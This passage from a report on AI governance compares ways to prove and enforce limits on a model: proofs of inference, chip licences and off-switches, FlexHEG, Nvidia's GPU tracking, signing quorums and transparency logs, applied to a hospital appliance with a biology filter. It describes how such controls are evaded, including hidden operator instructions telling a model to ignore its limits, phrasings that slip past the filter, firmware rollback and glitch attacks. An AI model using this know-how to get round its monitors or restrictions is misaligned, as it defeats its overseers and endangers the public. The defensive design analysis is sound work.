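This is a capability restriction with evidence that the system is applying it, although Duddu and He designed it for privacy, not to prove limits on what a model can do. A similar arrangement could put the appliance's model and biology filter in one TEE and attest to both. But the claim that little information leaks is based on experiments, and the attestations cannot make it more certain. Duddu and He's design also requires everyone to trust the chip maker and does not cover side-channel attacks, which infer secrets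 from clues such as the timing of a computation.

### Proofs that do not depend on a trusted chip

Anyone who obtained a chip maker's attestation keys could forge the evidence in all these TEE-based systems. A mathematical proof of inference avoids this risk. The operator publishes a commitment to the model's weights, a short value that fixes them as a hash would. It sends each answer with a proof that those weights produced it from the given prompt. The customer can check the proof without having the weights or trusting the operator's hardware.

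*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that does this for models with about 30 billion parameters. The system first converts the model to whole-number arithmetic. Ordinary AI chips round their results, and the rounding can vary with the order of the additions, so the same prompt doesn't always give the same numbers. Solberg's version fixes every rounding step, so the proof has a single correct result to confirm.

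The calculation then becomes an enormous set of equations. Checking every one would be at least as much work as running the model, so the proof combines them into large sums and uses a method called sumcheck. The prover claims that 2ⁿ terms add up to a certain total. In each of *n* rounds, it sends a short polynomial, and the verifier checks it against the previous claim and replies with a random number. After the last round, the verifier has to check only one value at a random point. If the total was false, the prover gets away with it with a probability of at most

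*nd* ÷ |*F*|

where *d* is the highest degree of the polynomials and |*F*| is how many random numbers the verifier could have chosen. For a sum of 2³⁰ terms with *d* = 3 and |*F*| ≈ 2¹²⁴, this is about 4 in 10³⁶. In practice, the prover derives the random numbers by hashing its own messages, so it can produce the whole proof alone and send it in one file. Solberg puts the error bound for the complete system at 2⁻¹⁰³.

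On one GPU, proving a sequence of 4,096 tokens from the model Qwen2.5-32B took 92.5 seconds and cost about 6.4 cents. Depending on the length and number of sequences, proofs for this model took 41 to 50 times as long as running it on Solberg's own software, and about 90 times as long as running it on faster commercial-style software. A TEE on a well-configured GPU adds a few percent of overhead. Across the three models that Solberg tested, the proofs were 106 to 477 MiB and took 19 to 56 seconds to check on one processor core.

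The whole-number version is also slightly less accurate. Its most likely next token matched the ordinary model's at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. On a broad test of knowledge, it scored 81.8%, compared with 83.2% for the ordinary model. The proof applies only to the whole-number version, so an operator would have to serve that version to customers and accept the lower accuracy.

A more serious limitation is that the proofs gradually reveal the weights. Each proof discloses a small random part of an encoded copy, and any half of that copy is enough to reconstruct the model. The expected share disclosed after *T* proofs is 1 − e^(−153*T* ÷ 2²²), which reaches one half at about 19,000 proofs. If the appliance produced 200 a day, anyone who collected them could recover the weights in a little over three months and run the model without the biology filter. Solberg therefore recommends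 the system only for models whose weights are already public.

For those models, Sable can detect an instruction that an operator secretly places before the customer's prompt, such as one telling the model to ignore its usual limits. A TEE might miss this. Sable's proof covers the entire sequence of tokens, and the customer needs that sequence to check it, so the check would fail if an instruction had been hidden from the customer. Operators who consider their standing instructions a trade secret will dislike having to disclose them.

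Anthropic's FlashProve makes different compromises. Solberg describes it as keeping the weights hidden and working on a version of Llama 4 with about 400 billion parameters. Its proofs are only about 18.8 MB each, but by default each one checks a single token, and a reply that the operator has cut short passes as complete. According to *Maverick* (2026), FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds to prove one token after a 1,024-token prompt, and the customer needs about 21 seconds to check the proof. Solberg's figures suggest about 9 seconds per proof when FlashProve processes 24 prompts together.

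*Maverick* moves the work to the customer's computer, which checks the server's calculations as they arrive, so the server only runs the model. For a model with about 400 GB of weights, the customer has to store 3.3 GB of data. This looks much more practical for a hospital that uses the cloud service every day, though not for a researcher who opens it in a browser.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) aims to prove answers from commercial services without revealing the weights or the hidden instructions. Keeping both secret would be the most useful combination for checking a restriction in a closed model. But the preprint, by a single independent researcher, reports 450 seconds of GPU time for a proof with a model of only 0.6 billion parameters, and part of the argument that the proofs do not reveal this information is unfinished.

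If the developer restricted a model by filtering biology out of its training data, a proof of inference shows that an answer came from that model. If the restriction is a separate guardrail, the operator also has to prove that the guardrail checked the answer and that the software enforced its decision. Sable's proof covers the output of only one model, so a developer would have to add those steps.

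Proofs suit the cloud service better than the appliance. A cloud customer can reject any answer that comes without a proof, but a hospital with copied weights can run them without producing proofs.

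## Limits enforced by the AI chip

A limit built into an AI chip covers every program the chip runs, so a hospital that moved copied weights to another machine would still face any limit in that machine's chip. Such a limit restricts computation rather than the model's answers. It may control whether the chip works at all, which other chips it can exchange data with, or how many operations it performs.

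Most proposals for these limits are meant to solve larger problems than a biology filter would. Some are meant to keep advanced chips from buyers whom US export rules exclude, and others to check that states are keeping an agreement on training large models.

### A chip that needs a licence

The simplest proposal is offline licensing, which requires a chip's owner to keep renewing a licence. O'Gara and colleagues suggest it for exports to countries where thieves or smugglers are likely to divert chips. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) works out a version that a chip maker could install on existing chips as a firmware update. The chip needs no internet connection, because its owner can request a licence by email and carry the file to the machine.

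Each licence names one chip and contains a licence number, an allowance and a regulator's signature. Petrie measures the allowance in clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor.

1. After secure boot, the chip looks in its memory for a licence.
2. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the number is higher than that of any licence it has used, that the allowance is a sensible figure, and that the regulator's signature is valid.
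3. If a check fails, the chip reports that it has no licence and does no computation.
4. If every check passes, it permanently records the licence number and adds the allowance to a meter.
5. The meter counts down with every clock cycle. At zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence.

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles per second would use up in just under a week. Every AI chip can already count its cycles. Petrie expects the design to be simpler than Nvidia's cryptocurrency mining limiter because it only has to switch the chip on or off, while Nvidia's limiter had to recognise a particular kind of work.

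The chip needs rollback protection, or its owner could reinstall firmware from before the licensing rule. It also needs an identity that is hard to change and memory that the owner cannot rewrite, to record which licences it has used. Nvidia's product brief for the H100 lists secure boot and rollback protection, and Petrie infers from this that the chip has the necessary memory. It is unclear how much of that memory is free. If the chip recorded each licence by blowing a fuse and had 100 spare fuses, weekly licences would use them up in less than two years. Longer licences would use fewer fuses, but a regulator that wanted to stop a chip would have to wait longer for the chip's last licence to run out. Petrie also describes an alternative that needs no record of used licences, in which the chip sends the regulator a fresh random number at each start and accepts only a licence that contains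 it.

The design inconveniences honest owners, because a chip loses its unused allowance when it is switched off. A hospital that restarted its appliance every night to clear out intruders would need a new licence every day. A dishonest owner could request licences early and save them in case the regulator stops issuing them. Petrie suggests that regulators demand attested evidence that a chip has used its earlier licences before they send more.

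In 2024 Petrie estimated that a robust version would take about six months to develop. In April 2026 Ansari still classed hardware-enforced licensing as an idea without a working prototype.

### Ten thousand locks on one chip

If a chip relies on a single firmware check, an attacker can unlock it by making it skip that check once. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading the check over thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block performs a simple but essential task, such as routing data left or right, and stops if it has no allowance. The allowance is zero whenever the chip powers on. To renew it, the block generates a random 128-bit number, the authority signs a licence containing that number, and the block checks the signature with a public key wired into its circuits.

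Petrie compares this to a deadman's switch, which stops a train when the driver lets go. An authority cannot reliably send an "off" signal to a hidden, disconnected chip, so the chip has to stop unless somebody keeps authorising it. To unlock the chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the essential circuits beside them, then repeat the work on each additional chip.

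Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up about 0.5% of an H100, which has 80 billion transistors. The arithmetic is right:

10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.005

The figure for one block is also reasonable. Published circuits for checking signatures use about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and the random number generator adds fewer than 100 gates. But the estimate leaves out the wiring that delivers licences to the blocks, and the share of transistors only roughly indicates the share of the chip's area.

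Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors leave little room once designers add defences against side-channel attacks and glitches (brief disturbances that make a circuit skip a step). Side-channel attacks are less of a concern for Petrie's main design, because its blocks store only a public key and have no secret to leak, but glitches are still a problem. Even if the defences doubled the size of every block, the blocks would take up only 1% of the chip. Finding that space would be easier than persuading a chip company to redesign and test its main product around the blocks.

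### Which chips may work together

A fixed set lets the chips in an approved group exchange data at full speed but keeps any connection outside the group slow. Ansari traces one version, with a limit of 1 gigabyte per second outside the group, to a request for comment from the US Commerce Department. An H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes per second with neighbouring chips. Training a very large model normally requires thousands of chips to share their results continually, so the slow connections would slow training down, but a small group could still run a finished model.

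*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how to get a similar result with encryption. Each chip's security hardware encrypts outgoing data and gives the key only to approved chips, so other chips can't read the data. The paper estimates that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links would take about 3% of its computing power.

New training methods are making these limits less useful. Ansari cites work on large-scale training over connections with a hundredth of the usual capacity, and start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents. In one of these projects, INTELLECT-1, the computers synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Nobody has published a figure for a speed limit that would block the largest training runs and spare ordinary scientific computing. Ansari rates fixed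 sets enforced by the chip as speculative.

### Counting operations

Laws already use the number of operations in training as a rough measure of a model's capability. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Regulators rely on developers to report the number of operations, but a chip could count them itself. The H100 has performance counters that do this, but its designers meant them for debugging, and software can access them through the firmware. Ansari considers these counters the weakest option against anyone who wants to cheat.

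Counting also becomes harder when many chips contribute to one model. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more. If each chip kept only a running total, B would send back a total of 3,000 with its result, and A would add its own 2,000 again and get 5,000. Petrie and Aarne avoid this by attaching a list to the data, with an entry for each contributing chip. A chip that receives a list keeps the higher figure for each entry, so it never counts the same work twice. For a million chips, the list would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data such clusters normally exchange.

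A developer could try to hide earlier training by saving a half-trained model, restarting the chips and loading the model as if it were new data. To counter this, Petrie and Aarne propose delaying the loading of outside data unless an auditor has vouched for it. With a cap of 10²⁶ operations per run and a delay of three months between runs, a developer who wanted 10²⁷ operations would need ten runs and more than two years.

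### Why the chip cannot judge an answer

A language model performs roughly two operations per parameter to write one token. An 8-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 16 billion operations per token, or 4.8 trillion for a 300-token answer. The total is the same whether the answer explains how to store a vaccine or how to make a virus more dangerous. In both cases the chip multiplies large tables of numbers, and the results become words only when software converts them.

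A cap that stops a training run at 10²⁶ operations would still allow about 20 trillion answers of that length. A cap low enough to prevent one harmful answer would also prevent all the harmless ones. Even a licence that slows the chip to 1% of its normal speed once the licence expires would not help much. An H100 reads its memory at about 3 terabytes per second, so at 1% it would still read about 30 gigabytes per second. An 8-billion-parameter model compressed to 4 gigabytes could then write up to seven tokens per second and finish the answer in under a minute.

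Caps on training have a similar gap. Ansari cites research showing that models far below the legal thresholds can pose significant risks, and that lowering the thresholds to catch them would disrupt much ordinary academic and commercial work. A developer can also train a large model, keep it private, and use its outputs to train a smaller one that stays under the limit.

Software can recognise some kinds of work from a chip's behaviour. According to Ansari, classifiers identified AI training in one dataset with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against people who disguise their work, and they can identify the type of computation but not its subject. Checking individual operations is not enough either, because someone can combine permitted operations to smuggle data out. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026),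 a proposed standard for protecting AI systems from very capable attackers, warns that current chips have no defence against this.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A chip could still support the biology restriction by running the model only with its filter. This is one use of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), the most ambitious proposal in the field. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a security system that would let rival states check each other's use of AI chips without seeing each other's secrets.

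The system seals one or more AI chips in an enclosure with a much smaller computer called the guarantee processor. All data and instructions going in or out pass through this processor, which can inspect, encrypt, sign or block them. If someone breaks into the enclosure, sensors trigger a mechanism that erases the secret keys. The mechanism can also make the AI chip useless by blowing many tiny fuses on it.

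A FlexHEG device could issue signed certificates about its work, and it could also enforce rules.

| Subject | What the device could certify | What the device could enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Location | The chip is near a trusted landmark | The chip stops if it cannot confirm its location |
| Training | A model took fewer than a stated number of operations | Training stops at the limit |
| Testing | A model scored below a stated level on a test of capability | Training stops if the model exceeds that level |
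| Model weights | Facts about how the owner has shared them | The weights leave the device only in encrypted form, for approved devices |

A certificate about past work needs only an enclosure that shows traces of tampering. An owner who promises future good behaviour could later cut out the guarantee processor and accept being detected, so enforcing the promise requires an enclosure that disables the chip before the processor can be removed.

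To enforce the biology restriction, the developer would encrypt the weights so that only a particular FlexHEG device could decrypt them, and only with the filter in place. This resembles releasing a key after attestation, except that the device's owner should be unable to defeat the hardware.

The guarantee processor also needs a way to determine what the AI chip is computing. Petrie and Aarne consider several methods, from keeping logs for human auditors to having developers declare each operation. If developers declared operations, the processor would recompute a random sample and compare the results. Double-checking one of the 192 main computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip would take about 1/192 of the chip's computing power. Large clusters would produce too much data for each device to store easily. At 10 kilobytes per second for each chip, a complete record for 100,000 chips would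 grow by a gigabyte every second, so the devices would have to divide the checking among themselves.

FlexHEG's rules are meant to change as AI does. The guarantee processor would accept new rules only if enough members of a named group had signed them, for instance *k* out of *n* governments. Adjusting a number within an agreed range might need fewer signatures than replacing the whole program. Petrie and colleagues also suggest that the device block the AI chip unless its owner installs an update regularly, perhaps every three months. This would require owners to update, which version fuses cannot do.

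Ansari reports that nobody has manufactured the full design or tested it against physical attacks. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that takes detailed measurements of a chip's power use, one of several sources of data a guarantee processor might use. To save time, they propose adapting the network card that connects a server to the rest of a data centre, because other companies can make such cards without Nvidia's help. That would suit large training runs. In the appliance, the whole model runs inside one server, so little of the data would pass through the network card, and the card would have to read the AI chip's memory directly.

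*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) is sceptical of putting the checks on the AI chip, because any improvement in security may then delay or change the whole chip, and the chip's maker has strong commercial reasons to resist that. The alternative is to run the checks on separate, purpose-built hardware. FlexHEG's adapted network card partly does this, but it still has to share an enclosure with the AI chip.

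### How close these limits are

Ansari's survey rates 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale. Some appear at more than one level because they have an easy and a difficult version.

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Export controls, inspections, cloud providers' power to refuse customers |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Locating chips with software, chip registries, attestation with commercial hardware |
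| Requires research and development | Plausible, but without a working prototype | On-chip counting, off-switches, hardware-enforced licences, FlexHEG certificates |
| Speculative | A concept with no clear way to build it | Fixed sets enforced by the chip, training that starts only when several parties approve |

The ratings are one researcher's reading of the published literature, and chip makers may have made further progress they haven't published. Even so, the mechanisms that are ready mostly monitor chips or control who can buy and rent them, while nearly all of those that would make a chip limit itself are unfinished. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also concludes that full governance by the chip is not yet available on most hardware, although it considers protection for model weights achievable with existing products.

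Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to 4 years and that the new chips would take 4 more years to become common, for a total of 5.5 to 8 years. Petrie and Aarne estimate 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts work. Most of the wait is for older chips without the mechanism to become obsolete. On Ansari's figures, a project that began in 2026 would finish between about 2032 and 2034. He expects the small group of countries that dominate advanced chip-making to lose that dominance between 2032 and 2036, after which they could no longer insist on such features. These dates are guesses, but they leave little time for delays.

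### What Nvidia's chips report now

The largest system in use, Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, only monitors GPUs. A data centre's operator installs the software on its servers, and it reports the GPUs' health, use and location to an online service run by Nvidia. According to Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, it cannot disable a GPU or change how one behaves. Installation was voluntary when Nvidia introduced the software, so a smuggler could decline to install it.

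The software estimates location partly from the time messages take to travel. A signal cannot go faster than light, so if a chip answers a server's challenge within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres away (300,000 kilometres per second × 0.005 seconds each way). Someone trying to cheat can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but cannot make it seem nearer. The method depends on the chip signing its answer with a key that nobody can copy to another machine.

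Nvidia made the program less voluntary in late 2026. In early November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, cloud companies in that region reportedly had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings preferred access to chips. On 30 November, the company announced that all "neoclouds" (firms that specialise in renting out AI processors) outside the United States must install Fleet Intelligence, so that Nvidia can confirm the identity and location of their chips during US government audits.

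The program covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery, but has not announced any penalties. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Nvidia gave no starting date and that the program still only reads data. The program can use cryptographic attestation on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, so a verifier has more reason to worry that a dishonest operator has altered the reports from Hopper chips.

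Fleet Intelligence is closer to a tamper-evident seal than to a lock. It may reveal that a chip has moved, but the chip will keep working in its new location.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of tracking. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. By early December the bill had cleared the last approval it needed to go into the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. It was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

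The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track or inventory advanced AI chips that leave the country. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the definition from the March version, which covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including "periodic on-site audits". The department would choose among these and would have up to a year to impose the requirement. The result could be much less than a lock, since nothing in the quoted definition requires a chip to be able to switch itself off. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also objects that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence.

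It is unclear how hard the industry finds chip tracking. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the act, later said that Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the staff never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's new rule for neoclouds suggests that at least a software version is practical.

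### The argument over off-switches

Supporters of the Chip Security Act argue that export controls are weak if nobody can check where a chip goes after its sale. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, says the act would limit rivals' access to American computing power. US prosecutors allege that a middleman bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, that some of them went on to China, and that those involved used replica servers to fool inspectors. No court has ruled on these claims, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). If the claims are true, they are a good argument for checking a chip's cryptographic identity as well as counting servers.

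*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes licences and caps on operations as a "pause button" that would let governments or a treaty body halt large training runs on chips already in use. Petrie's paper on firmware licences also describes an incentive for chip makers. If a chip stops working without a licence, governments might let companies sell it to customers whom export rules now exclude.

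Nvidia accepts monitoring but opposes kill switches, and says that its GPUs have none. David Reber, its chief security officer, argued in a company blog post in August 2025 that a built-in off-switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. The objection is serious because anyone who stole a licensing system's signing keys could unlock chips, and an attacker who destroyed the keys or blocked new licences could eventually shut down every chip that depended on them. Petrie's proposed remedies include backup keys and licences that last for days, so that an authority has time to restore contact. Those measures reduce the danger, but a hospital that relied on the appliance could still lose it if the licensing system failed.

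China worries that chips may already contain such controls. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors. The suspicion is hard to dispel because outsiders cannot inspect most of a GPU's design or firmware, and American lawmakers were calling for tracking at the time. Ansari expects many countries that import chips to reject remote disablement whatever its technical merits, because it would give the states that make the chips power over everyone else's computers. He points out that even the International Atomic Energy Agency cannot remotely switch off a country's nuclear plants.

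FlexHEG's designers would answer this objection by publishing the guarantee processor's design, letting each side compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips, and perhaps installing three processors from different manufacturers that act only on a majority vote. These measures could persuade a suspicious government that the guarantee processor had no hidden functions, but not that the AI chip beside it had none, because that chip would still be Nvidia's closed design.

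## Who can change a lock

Much of the argument over off-switches in AI chips is about who would hold the keys, and the same question arises for the biology filter. The update authority is whoever holds the keys needed to change a lock. The appliance cannot distinguish a signed repair from a signed change that weakens the filter, so anyone who can repair the lock can normally loosen it too.

### Five possible update authorities

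| Update authority | Who can loosen or repair the lock | If a thief copies a key | If a holder loses a key | If a court or government demands a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Nobody | There is no key to copy | There is no key to lose | The developer cannot comply |
| The developer alone | The developer | The thief can loosen every appliance | Repairs stop | One order is enough |
| The developer and a regulator, who must both sign | The two together | The thief still needs the other key | Repairs stop | A government that controls the regulator has to compel only the developer |
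| Any three of five holders | Any three together | The thief needs two more keys | The other four carry on | Orders have to reach three holders |
| The device owner | The hospital | The thief can loosen that hospital's appliance | That hospital's repairs stop | An order affects one hospital |

A developer could stop anyone from changing the lock by destroying the private signing key after the last release. This protects against theft of the key and coercion of the developer, but it also makes every mistake permanent, including any bug that lets the hospital turn the filter off. That might be acceptable for a few hundred lines of start-up code, but it is a poor choice for a filter, which needs updates because people keep finding new ways to word a forbidden request.

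Most products leave the developer in sole control, which makes repairs quick but gives a government a single company to pressure. In 2016 a US court ordered Apple to create software that would let the FBI make unlimited guesses at the passcode of a dead attacker's iPhone. The phone would have accepted the software only with Apple's signature. Apple fought the order, and the government withdrew its request after someone else got into the phone.

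If a regulator holds a second key, the developer cannot quietly loosen the filter to please customers. O'Gara and colleagues argue that government bodies are better placed than companies to pursue safety without commercial pressure. They also warn that governments could use hardware controls for surveillance and to suppress legitimate activities. If the developer and the regulator must both sign each change, neither can weaken the filter alone, but either can delay an urgent repair.

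An owner who holds the key, such as a hospital, can loosen the restriction at will. The lock may still stop an intruder or a junior employee, but it does not restrict the owner.

### Three signatures out of five

A quorum is the smallest number of key holders whose agreement is enough to change a lock. For example, if the developer, a regulator, a hospital association, a university laboratory and an independent auditor each have a key, and the appliance accepts an update signed by any three of them, the quorum is three.

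In the simplest version, the appliance stores all five public keys. Each holder who approves an update signs the same hash of the update and its version number. The appliance runs the update if it has valid signatures from at least three different keys. If it did not check that the keys were different, one holder could approve an update alone by signing three times.

Some chips can check only one key at start-up. For these, the holders can use a threshold signature, in which each has a share of a single private key. One way to make the shares is to draw a parabola that crosses the vertical axis at a height equal to the key, and give each holder one point on the curve. Any three points determine the parabola, but infinitely many parabolas pass through any two. Real systems do this with whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, so that two shares reveal nothing about the key. Each of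 the three signers uses a share to calculate part of a signature, and the parts combine into an ordinary signature. Nobody has to reassemble the key on a computer, where a thief could copy it.

If a thief steals each key with probability *p* over some period, and the thefts are independent, the probability of losing at least three of the five is

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

The 10 is the number of ways to choose three keys from five, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose four. With *p* = 0.05, the terms are about 0.00113, 0.00003 and 0.0000003, which add up to about 0.00116. The chance that a single key is stolen is 0.05, about 43 times as high.

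The same formula gives the chance that honest holders cannot issue an update, because updates stall when at least three holders are unavailable. If each is unavailable with probability 0.1, that chance is 0.0081 + 0.00045 + 0.00001 ≈ 0.0086, compared with 0.1 for a single holder.

| Signatures required | Chance that a thief can sign an update | Chance that honest holders cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
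| 2 of 2 | 0.0025 | 0.19 |
| 1 of 5 | 0.23 | 0.00001 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.023 | 0.0005 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.0012 | 0.0086 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.00003 | 0.081 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.0000003 | 0.41 |

On these assumptions, requiring three of five signatures is better on both counts than requiring both the developer and the regulator to sign. Requiring all five makes theft extremely unlikely but leaves the appliance without repairs about two times in five.

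The assumption that the five holders fail independently is doubtful. They might all buy the same model of signing device, fall for the same fraudulent email, or be subject to the same court. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a flaw in a shared signing device exposes every key. The chance of losing the quorum rises to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0012 ≈ 0.011, almost ten times the earlier figure. Adding more holders with the same device would hardly reduce it, but using different devices in different countries might. Absences can also coincide, for example over a public holiday.

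The calculation also leaves out holders who sign willingly. If the laboratory and the auditor depend on the developer for money, or sign whatever it sends them, the developer still has sole control. Their signatures add protection only if they inspect and test each release themselves. FlexHEG's proposed quorum of governments would have to do similar work.

### Quick to tighten, slow to loosen

If a researcher discovers on a Friday night that a certain phrase gets dangerous questions past the biology filter, waiting until Monday for three signatures could be harmful. An asymmetric rule would let any one of the five holders tighten the restriction immediately, for instance by suspending all specialist questions about pathogens. Loosening it would require three signatures and a delay of, say, 14 days, during which anyone could examine the change and object.

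The appliance first has to determine whether a change tightens or loosens the restrictions. This is easy for a list of permissions, such as the eight that the appliance's fuses control, but impossible for a new filter model, which might block more questions about toxins and fewer about viruses. The appliance also cannot determine this for new software, so software updates, including urgent security fixes, have to take the slow route. The designer could let three holders skip the delay in an emergency, but they could then also loosen the filter without delay.

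The appliance also needs a clock that its administrators cannot change. Otherwise, the hospital could end the 14-day delay at any time by setting the clock forward.

The rule makes it easy to tighten restrictions maliciously, because a thief needs only one of the five keys. On the figures above, the chance of stealing at least one is 0.23. The thief could withdraw web search, file sending and then every subject the model may discuss, until the appliance was useless. The developer could do the same to put pressure on a customer, or a government could order a single holder to do it. The hospital would then wait at least two weeks for three other people to restore the appliance. If the appliance recorded the change by blowing fuses, nobody could restore it.

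A designer can limit the damage by making an emergency restriction lapse after a week unless three holders confirm it, and by protecting a basic set of functions from any single signature. The permanent fuses should also require a quorum. Lapsing creates a smaller problem, because a hospital that preferred the old behaviour could disconnect the appliance for the week, though a disconnected appliance might never have received the restriction.

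### A public record of every release

A delay before loosening a lock is useful only if people can see the pending change. A transparency log is a public list of signed releases that its operator can add to but cannot alter or shorten without leaving evidence. Each entry contains the release's hash, version number and signatures.

The log's operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains, called the root. The operator signs and publishes the root. To prove that a release is in the log, the operator supplies the hashes needed to compute the root from that release's entry. For a log with about a million entries (2²⁰), this takes only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries unchanged. Web browsers already rely on such logs to expose wrongly issued website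 certificates.

If the appliance refuses any package without proof that it is in the log, nobody can secretly give one hospital an unfiltered build. The build has to be logged even if a court has forbidden the developer to talk about it. A thief with enough stolen keys also has to log the malicious release, and a developer that checks the log will find a version it never made. Re-signing an old, permissive version under a higher version number also creates a new log entry.

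The log cannot prevent any of these releases. Without a delay, an appliance could install a malicious version minutes after it appeared, before anyone looked. The entry contains a hash, so an outsider still needs the source code to learn what changed. A dishonest operator could also show the hospital a different list from the one everyone else sees. To catch this, independent witnesses can compare the roots they receive and countersign them, and the appliance can require their signatures.

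A log records only the changes that pass through it. If the hospital defeats the start-up checks and edits the filter, the edit will not appear in the log. The operator of a hosted model can also change it silently without creating an entry, unless the operator has to log changes.

### A lock that the owner may open, but not silently

Many Android phones have a lock that the owner is allowed to open. A locked phone starts only an operating system with a valid signature, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Device state*. An unlocked phone shows a warning and then starts whatever system its owner has installed. The owner switches between the two states with a command and confirms the choice, and the phone erases its data each time.

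The erasure protects the owner because a thief who unlocks a stolen phone to install other software cannot read the photographs on it, and an owner whose phone somebody has secretly unlocked will notice that everything is gone. *Device Integrity*, a copy of Android's compatibility rules, also requires makers to record the unlocked state in tamper-evident storage, so that the bootloader can detect whether software inside Android has changed it.

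At each start, the bootloader passes one of three colours to the operating system, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Boot flow*.

| Colour | State of the phone | Whose software it starts |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Locked | The maker's |
| Yellow | Locked with a key that the owner has installed | The maker's or software signed with the owner's key |
| Orange | Unlocked | Anyone's |

Yellow is an especially useful state because the owner can replace the maker's software and still have secure boot. Google's Pixel phones offer it. Under Android's guidance, installing the key should require physical confirmation, and only the end user should be able to do it, so that a factory or reseller cannot add a key in advance.

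The e Foundation's *What is the bootloader?*, a guide from the organisation behind an alternative version of Android, warns that some apps will not run on an unlocked phone. A bank, for example, may not trust a phone whose operating system could be recording passwords. The bank's app cannot rely on the colour the operating system reports, since an altered system could report "green", so it needs remote attestation.

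Android's evidence is less durable than Samsung's warranty fuse. An owner can return the phone to green by reinstalling the maker's software and locking it again, although this erases the data again. Owners can unlock a phone only if its maker allows it. The Android Open Source Project's *Lock and unlock the bootloader* has makers declare, when they build the software, whether a phone supports unlocking. In 2023, Asus shut down the servers that its phones needed for unlocking, and Samsung has reportedly removed the option from its newer software.

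The appliance could have a similar arrangement. If the hospital unlocked it, the machine would erase the key to the weights, and the developer's server would not resend the key while attestation showed that the machine was unlocked. The hospital would lose the developer's model but keep an expensive server that could run any other model. This arrangement depends on the developer being able to withhold the weights, so it would not work for a cap on training built into a chip. An owner who unlocked the chip would gain the computing power that the cap was meant to deny.

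### Who should have the last word

The first argument for owner control is repair. The hospital may need its appliance after the developer stops supporting it or goes out of business. If only the developer can sign updates, nobody else can fix a security hole. Independent researchers will also find it harder to check whether the locked software is fair to the hospital.

Owners also have reason to worry that locks will be used for purposes other than safety. O'Gara and colleagues list as a possible benefit that chip companies could enforce their terms of service, for instance against customers who link cheap gaming processors together to train AI. Those customers might see this as a way to make them buy more expensive chips. A mechanism that can block dangerous biology can also block a competitor's software, and the owner may not be able to tell which it is blocking.

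The argument for restrictions that owners cannot remove is that other people bear the risk. Someone who unlocks a phone mostly endangers their own data, so it is reasonable just to warn them and erase the phone. But if someone at the hospital uses the appliance to make a pathogen more dangerous, most of the victims will have had no say in the decision to unlock it. And if the filter is also meant to stop the hospital's own staff, giving the hospital the key defeats its purpose.

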